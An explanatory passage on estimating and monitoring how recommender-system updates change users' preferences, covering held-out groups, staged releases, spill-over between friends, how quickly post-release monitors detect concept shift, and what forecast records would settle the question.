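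Carroll and colleagues trained the network on logs from a mixture of recommenders, and they expect the method to work on real data only if those data also come from many different recommenders. If a new recommender leads users into histories unlike any in the logs, the network has to extrapolate. The method also assumes a particular choice model. In their test, using a wrong choice model did little damage and resulted in worse predictions of choices. But different preferences can produce exactly the same choices, and then no amount of behavioural data can distinguish them.

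The logs also come from people whom earlier recommenders have changed. If a reader acquired a taste for crime stories last year, a forecast that begins today includes that taste in its starting point. The researchers therefore train a second network to infer users' initial preferences from their later choices, then simulate the new recommender from the beginning. This gives an estimate of the initial preferences but not of the beliefs and habits that came with them. The standard of safety is also a moral choice, as discussed earlier in relation to baselines, and random recommendations influence people too.

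### Held-out users and staged release

A company can avoid much of this guesswork with a *held-out group*, a random sample of users who keep the old version, or get no personalized recommendations, while everyone else gets the new version. An outside event such as an election affects both groups, so comparing them removes most of the exogenous drift that distorted the calculation from successive models. If the held-out group has never had the system, its preferences approximate the inaction baseline.

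Contact between users makes the comparison less reliable. Suppose an update raises a reader's click rate by 6 percentage points through the reader's own feed, and by up to 4 more through friends, in proportion to how many of them have it. A full release would raise the rate by 10 points. If 1% of users get the update, their rate rises by about 6 points and everyone else's hardly changes. If 99% get it, their rate rises by about 10 points and the held-out group's by about 4. The difference between the groups is 6 points at any stage of the release, so the company would underestimate the effect of a full release by 40%. Assigning whole communities to one version helps if few friendships cross between communities. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues leave these spill-over effects to future work.

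If almost everyone has used recommenders for years, earlier versions and other companies' apps have already changed the held-out readers. Keeping them on the old version shows what the update adds, but not what they would have been like without any recommender. Writers and video makers also adapt to the version that most people use, so the held-out group sees different material even though its recommender hasn't changed. People who have never used such an app would be a better comparison in this respect, but there are few of them, and they probably differ from other people in many ways.

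In a *staged release*, a company gives the update to a small share of users first, then to more if nothing goes wrong. The first users get the full change, whereas each step in Li and colleagues' procedure makes a small change for everyone. A staged release limits how many people a bad update can harm, but its early stages reveal almost nothing about influence between friends.

Both approaches take time. If readers move a fifth of the remaining distance towards their eventual response each month, a one-month trial would measure 20% of that response, and a trial would need 11 months to measure 90%. A company that releases a new model every month would have replaced the tested one many times by then. It could extrapolate from the first few months, but it would need to know that the response will continue along the same curve.

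### How long a monitor takes to notice

Companies also monitor a model after release so they can withdraw it if users respond badly. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly such a monitor detects a small change. They used classifiers that sort requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants and answer only when they are likely to be right. They turned some of the confident, correct answers into errors without changing the requests. Monitoring the inputs alone can't reveal this kind of change, which is called concept shift.

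The monitor followed two signals, checked them at 40 points and obtained correct labels for 5% of the traffic. Its detection rate for a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes was only 11.3%, presumably the share of runs in which it raised an alarm, since 17 of the 150 runs is 11.3%. The researchers created the shift themselves, so the result measures how fast the monitor detects a shift, not how fast users change.

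Small shifts take many labelled cases to detect. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 540 labelled cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the company checks 40 times and divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks, it needs about 1,240 cases, or about 25,000 requests if 5% of requests are labelled. A large platform could collect that many clicks in minutes, but a guarantee about false beliefs would require more than a thousand completed surveys. If beliefs change slowly, the effect will also be smaller in the early surveys.

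The system can also determine which outcomes anyone observes. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes an old version of this problem in medicine, where a diagnostic test's result affects whether the patient has the biopsy that would show if the test was right. A news app similarly collects little data on how readers would react to stories it rarely shows them. The paper identifies only one earlier work on monitoring models that influence their own data.

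Detecting a shift doesn't restore the guarantee. When Priye and colleagues set the shift at 5%, recalibrating on fresh labels brought the share of correct answers back to 91.3%, but the classifiers then answered only about half of the requests. At 10%, the classifiers could no longer certify any answers. Certification also takes much more data when a model's error rate is close to the limit. With fifty groups of requests and an error limit of 10%, a group with a true error rate of 5% needs 450 labelled examples for an 80% chance of passing, while a group with a rate of 9% needs 13,407.

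### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The most direct test would be a public record of forecasts. Before each update, a company would state an upper limit on users' eventual response, by any method it chooses. It would then release the update to whole communities, keep others on the old version until behaviour levelled off, and check whether the limit had held. If 59 limits in a row held and the updates were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the method works at least 95% of the time. One company releasing monthly would need almost five years to build that record, though several companies could pool their results.

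Partial evidence would arrive sooner. A company could give the same update to scattered individuals in one region and to whole communities in another. If the measured effects agreed, influence between friends would be small, and ordinary held-out groups would be good enough. The company could also estimate its sensitivity at each of several updates. Stable estimates would support using past updates to set the margin for the next one. If the estimates varied widely, a limit based on last year's users might not protect this year's.

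Experiments with simulated responses can't show whether a limit set before a release would hold for real users, or whether a company would find out before its next update. These include experiments by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, who added simulated responses to real census data.
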